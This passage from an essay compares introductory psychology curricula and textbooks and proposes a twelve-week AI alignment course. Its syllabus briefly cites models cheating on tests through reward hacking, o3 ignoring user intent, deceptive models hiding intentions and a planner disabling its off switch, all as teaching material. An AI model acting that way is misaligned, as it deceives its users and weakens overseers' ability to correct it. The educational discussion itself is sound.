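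A working group of the American Psychological Association (APA) proposed, in *Strengthening Introductory Psychology* (Gurung, Hackathorn and colleagues, 2016), an explicit model for the course. The model has scientific methods as its foundation and divides the rest of psychology into five "pillars". Baylor University, which has a textbook based on the model, lists topics under each pillar.

| Group | Examples of topics |
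|---|---|
| Biological | Sensation, consciousness |
| Cognitive | Memory, perception, intelligence |
| Developmental | Life-span development, learning, language |
| Social and personality | Personality, motivation and emotion, gender |
| Mental and physical health | Disorders, therapies |

Some themes, such as ethics and cultural diversity, run through all five groups. Teachers still have plenty of choice over which topics to cover. According to Lumen Learning, which publishes course materials, the APA encourages them to cover at least one topic from each group in depth. Gurung and colleagues warn against trying to cover all of psychology in one term.

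The American Psychological Association (APA) later worked out the details through its Introductory Psychology Initiative. Macmillan Learning lists the initiative's four tasks as agreeing on what students should learn, suggesting ways to structure the course, training teachers, and helping students use the material after the course. The APA drafted the learning outcomes at a summit in July 2019, circulated them for comment, and revised them a year later. One outcome is that students can identify basic concepts and research findings. Committee members could support this regardless of which theory they preferred.

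Psychologists also find it easier to agree about methods than about theories. *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs* reports consensus on 34 items for teaching research methods in British degrees. Almost 90 per cent of participants thought students must learn to describe data properly before using it to draw conclusions about a wider population.

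American instructors now teach much the same topics in introductory psychology. Nevid, Keating and Jaeger (2023), in *Topical coverage in teaching introductory psychology*, surveyed 287 instructors at 212 institutions and found that the course was very similar at different types of institution, with all of the model's five topic groups well represented. But the model may not be the reason, because the topics largely matched the chapters of standard textbooks, which were already alike. Richmond and colleagues found no data on whether the APA's earlier recommendations had worked.

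The textbooks are similar mostly in which chapters they include. *Not Quite on the Same Page* (Slade and Gurung, 2024) compared five common textbooks and found 3,878 key terms. Only 154 of these (4 per cent) appeared in all five books, and 71 per cent appeared in just one. Students who take the same course at different universities can therefore learn largely different vocabularies.

### What students remember and what textbooks get wrong

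A broad course gives students little time with any one subject. A psychologist quoted in Psych Learning Curve's *Retooling psych 101* admitted that it can feel like "a bunch of disparate topics". Students also forget much of the introductory material. Trinity College (2021) cites research in which even final-year psychology students retained only about 60 per cent of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Overturning Myths in Introductory Psychology* reports that within two years many students go back to believing common myths, such as that people use only 10 per cent of their brains.

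The psychologist Douglas Bernstein, who reviewed this research, wants to teach much less content and have students investigate a popular belief instead. They might start with the claim that eyewitness testimony is the best kind of evidence, then collect support for it and judge how good it is. They would then look for evidence against the claim and decide as a group what they can reasonably conclude. This sounds more memorable than a lecture on eyewitnesses, but Bernstein argues from the failure of the usual course and doesn't show that his alternative works better.

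Psychology textbooks give a lot of space to how science works. In *Scientific literacy*, Macias counted an average of 21 pages on the subject, about three times as many as in biology textbooks and ten times as many as in physics and chemistry textbooks. Psychology students also scored higher on scientific literacy, though people who choose psychology may already differ from other students. But *Failing Grade* examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89 per cent of those that explained statistical significance did so incorrectly.

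Textbooks have also kept findings that specialists no longer trust. *Education or Indoctrination?* (Ferguson, Brown and Torres, 2018) examined 24 leading textbooks and found that many repeated scientific legends as fact or failed to say that a subject was controversial. A well-known case is the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Critics argue that the "guards" may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. According to Bartels (2023), two surveys found that only 18 and 7 per cent of textbooks discussed this problem.

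Textbooks have improved only partly since then. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Brown and Ferguson compared 16 textbooks from 2018 with 18 from 2023. They found that coverage of video game violence had become more accurate, but coverage of corporal punishment and of the brain's ability to change had become more biased. Publishers had also removed many difficult topics instead of explaining the disagreement. Only two professors rated the books, and the researchers already believed that textbooks treated some of these topics badly, so people with other views need to check the ratings.

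### What this means for premise 4

Psychology is a clear counterexample to the strict version of premise 4. Psychologists built a standard course without a shared theory or even shared definitions, by agreeing on a list of subjects and on how to test claims.

The weaker version of the argument, that without agreement a course depends more on particular people's tastes, fits psychology well. Only 4 per cent of the key terms appear in all the textbooks. Textbook authors choose which of the others to include, and many have presented doubtful findings as fact. An alignment course could have the same problem, with AI companies and a few popular teachers in place of textbook authors.

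Unlike alignment, psychology already had departments, professors and plenty of students when the APA proposed its model. The case therefore shows that people can standardise a course while they disagree about theory, but not that they can create a new department while they disagree.

### A twelve-week alignment course

A lecturer could copy psychology's plan by starting with methods and then spending two weeks on each of five approaches to alignment. To avoid the textbooks' worst mistake, she would also tell students how settled each week's main question is, using three labels. An "established result" is one that people can check even if they disagree about its importance. A "disputed inference" is a conclusion that some researchers draw from the evidence and others reject. An "open question" is one nobody yet has the evidence or arguments to settle.

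| Week | Approach | Question and material | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods | What makes a comparison fair? Betley's two models trained on insecure code | Established result |
| 2 | Methods | How much can a few trials show? o3's answers about its own cheating | Established result |
| 3 | Training | Do models cheat to get high scores? METR's examples of reward hacking | Established result |
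| 4 | Training | Will inoculation prompting work on stronger models? MacDiarmid's experiment and Hubinger's doubts | Disputed inference |
| 5 | Supervision | Can a weak model help to train a stronger one? The experiment by Burns and colleagues | Established result |
| 6 | Supervision | Can people supervise work they cannot check? Scalable oversight and AI control | Open question |
| 7 | Interpretability | How does a small network do arithmetic? Neel Nanda's study of a network that adds numbers as if on a clock face | Established result |
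| 8 | Interpretability | Would interpretability expose a deceptive model? One hopeful essay and one sceptical one | Disputed inference |
| 9 | Agent foundations | When would an ideal planner disable its off switch? The proof and its assumptions | Established result |
| 10 | Agent foundations | Will advanced AI behave like that planner? Soares's sharp left turn and the replies to it | Disputed inference |
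| 11 | Values and society | Can a majority vote combine people's preferences? Voting cycles | Established result |
| 12 | Values and society | Whose intentions should AI follow? Moral and political arguments | Open question |

Week 2 needs only simple mathematics. Suppose that o3 would admit to ignoring the user's intention only 74 per cent of the time, and that its answers are independent. The chance of ten admissions in a row, which METR recorded, would still be 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Ten answers are therefore good evidence that o3 usually admits it, but not proof that it always would. An exercise like this would also give students a sounder idea of statistical evidence than many psychology textbooks do.

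Week 11 can start with three people ranking three ways for an AI to answer a political question. The first person prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the AI gives, a majority would have preferred a different one. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but developers still have to decide whose preferences to count and what to do about the cycle, so week 12 is an open question.

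For assessment, each student could reproduce one of the established results and write the best case for a position they reject. If several careful students failed to reproduce a result, the lecturer would have a reason to stop teaching it as established the following year. Psychology's experience suggests that the lecturer will have to do this now and then.

The plan has the same weakness as the psychology course, because two weeks on interpretability won't prepare anyone to do research on it. The course would suit students who want an overview of the field before choosing an advanced course. They would need some programming and basic probability, and the lecturer would probably need a colleague's help with either the proofs or the experiments.

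### Who would still object

The plan can accommodate disagreement about how hard alignment is, and in weeks 4, 8 and 10 students practice judging whether today's experiments apply to later systems. It handles the different meanings of "alignment" less well, because it covers AI's effects on society only in the last two weeks.

The course can't satisfy someone who thinks most current research is irrelevant. Soares supports more interpretability research, so he might accept the course with some complaints. A stricter pessimist, who expects studying today's models to teach us nothing about much more capable ones, would see weeks 3 to 8 as largely a waste of time. Giving her approach an equal share, with two weeks on agent foundations, would not change her mind, because she objects to the content of the other weeks.

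A critic on the other side, who shares Timnit Gebru's view that AI safety draws attention away from present harms, could similarly object that the course covers those harms last, if at all. The lecturer can invite both critics to speak, but will already have rejected most of what they want by setting the timetable.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with Zagaria and colleagues, who would not be satisfied with a chapter on evolutionary psychology because they want the theory to organise all the other chapters. The psychology course works partly because most teachers are willing to treat such a theory as one subject among many.

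### Teaching the conflicts

Gerald Graff, an English professor, proposed building a course around disagreements like these. In *Beyond the Culture Wars* (1992), he discussed the American dispute over which books universities should teach. Students heard one professor assume something the next one rejected, but rarely saw the two argue about it. Graff thought universities should let students join the argument instead of waiting for professors to settle it. When he taught Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, for example, he also assigned Chinua Achebe's essay condemning it as racist.

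This would suit the strict pessimist better than the twelve-week plan. A lecturer could ask throughout the term whether research on current models helps with more capable ones, using experiments and proofs as evidence. Two lecturers with opposite views could teach the course together, as long as they agreed on the reading list.

One objection is that beginners cannot judge disputes among experts. A student who reads Hubinger and Soares can't easily tell who understands training better, and may side with the better writer. The problem is worse in alignment than in literature. Graff's students could read Conrad and check Achebe's quotations, but some of the evidence that would settle the argument about superhuman AI doesn't exist yet.

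Graff's answer came partly from his own education. He disliked reading until he came across critics arguing over the ending of *Huckleberry Finn*, which gave him a reason to read the novel closely. In his view, students don't have to master a subject before they meet its controversies, because the controversies help them see what is worth learning. This is one person's experience, and he became a professor of literature, so it may not generalize to the average student.

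Beginners can judge parts of a dispute without deciding who is right overall. In week 4, they can check whether MacDiarmid's misaligned models revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, and whether Hubinger's worry depends on later models hiding theirs. In week 10, they can look for the step at which Soares assumes a sudden jump in ability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman also pointed out that people who can't follow a technical argument can still look at experts' past records and at interests that might bias them. In alignment, interests are easier to check than records, because many predictions are about systems that nobody has built.

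A different risk of teaching conflicts is that students come to think everything is a matter of opinion. Opponents of evolution later used the slogan "teach the controversy" to get their objections into American biology classes, although biologists had no serious doubt that evolution happened. An alignment lecturer could make a similar mistake by staging a debate on whether models ever cheat on tests. Marking the status of each question helps prevent this, because students would debate only the disputed inferences and open questions. The labels could be biased, so a lecturer should ask someone who disagrees with her to check them before term, and show students any labels the two could not agree on.

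A lecturer can test whether beginners learn to judge disputes this way. She could give students a short exchange between two researchers in week 1 and a different one in week 12, and ask them each time what the two sides agree on and what evidence would change each side's mind. Half the class should get the exchanges in the opposite order, in case one is easier. A colleague could then mark the answers without knowing which week they came from.
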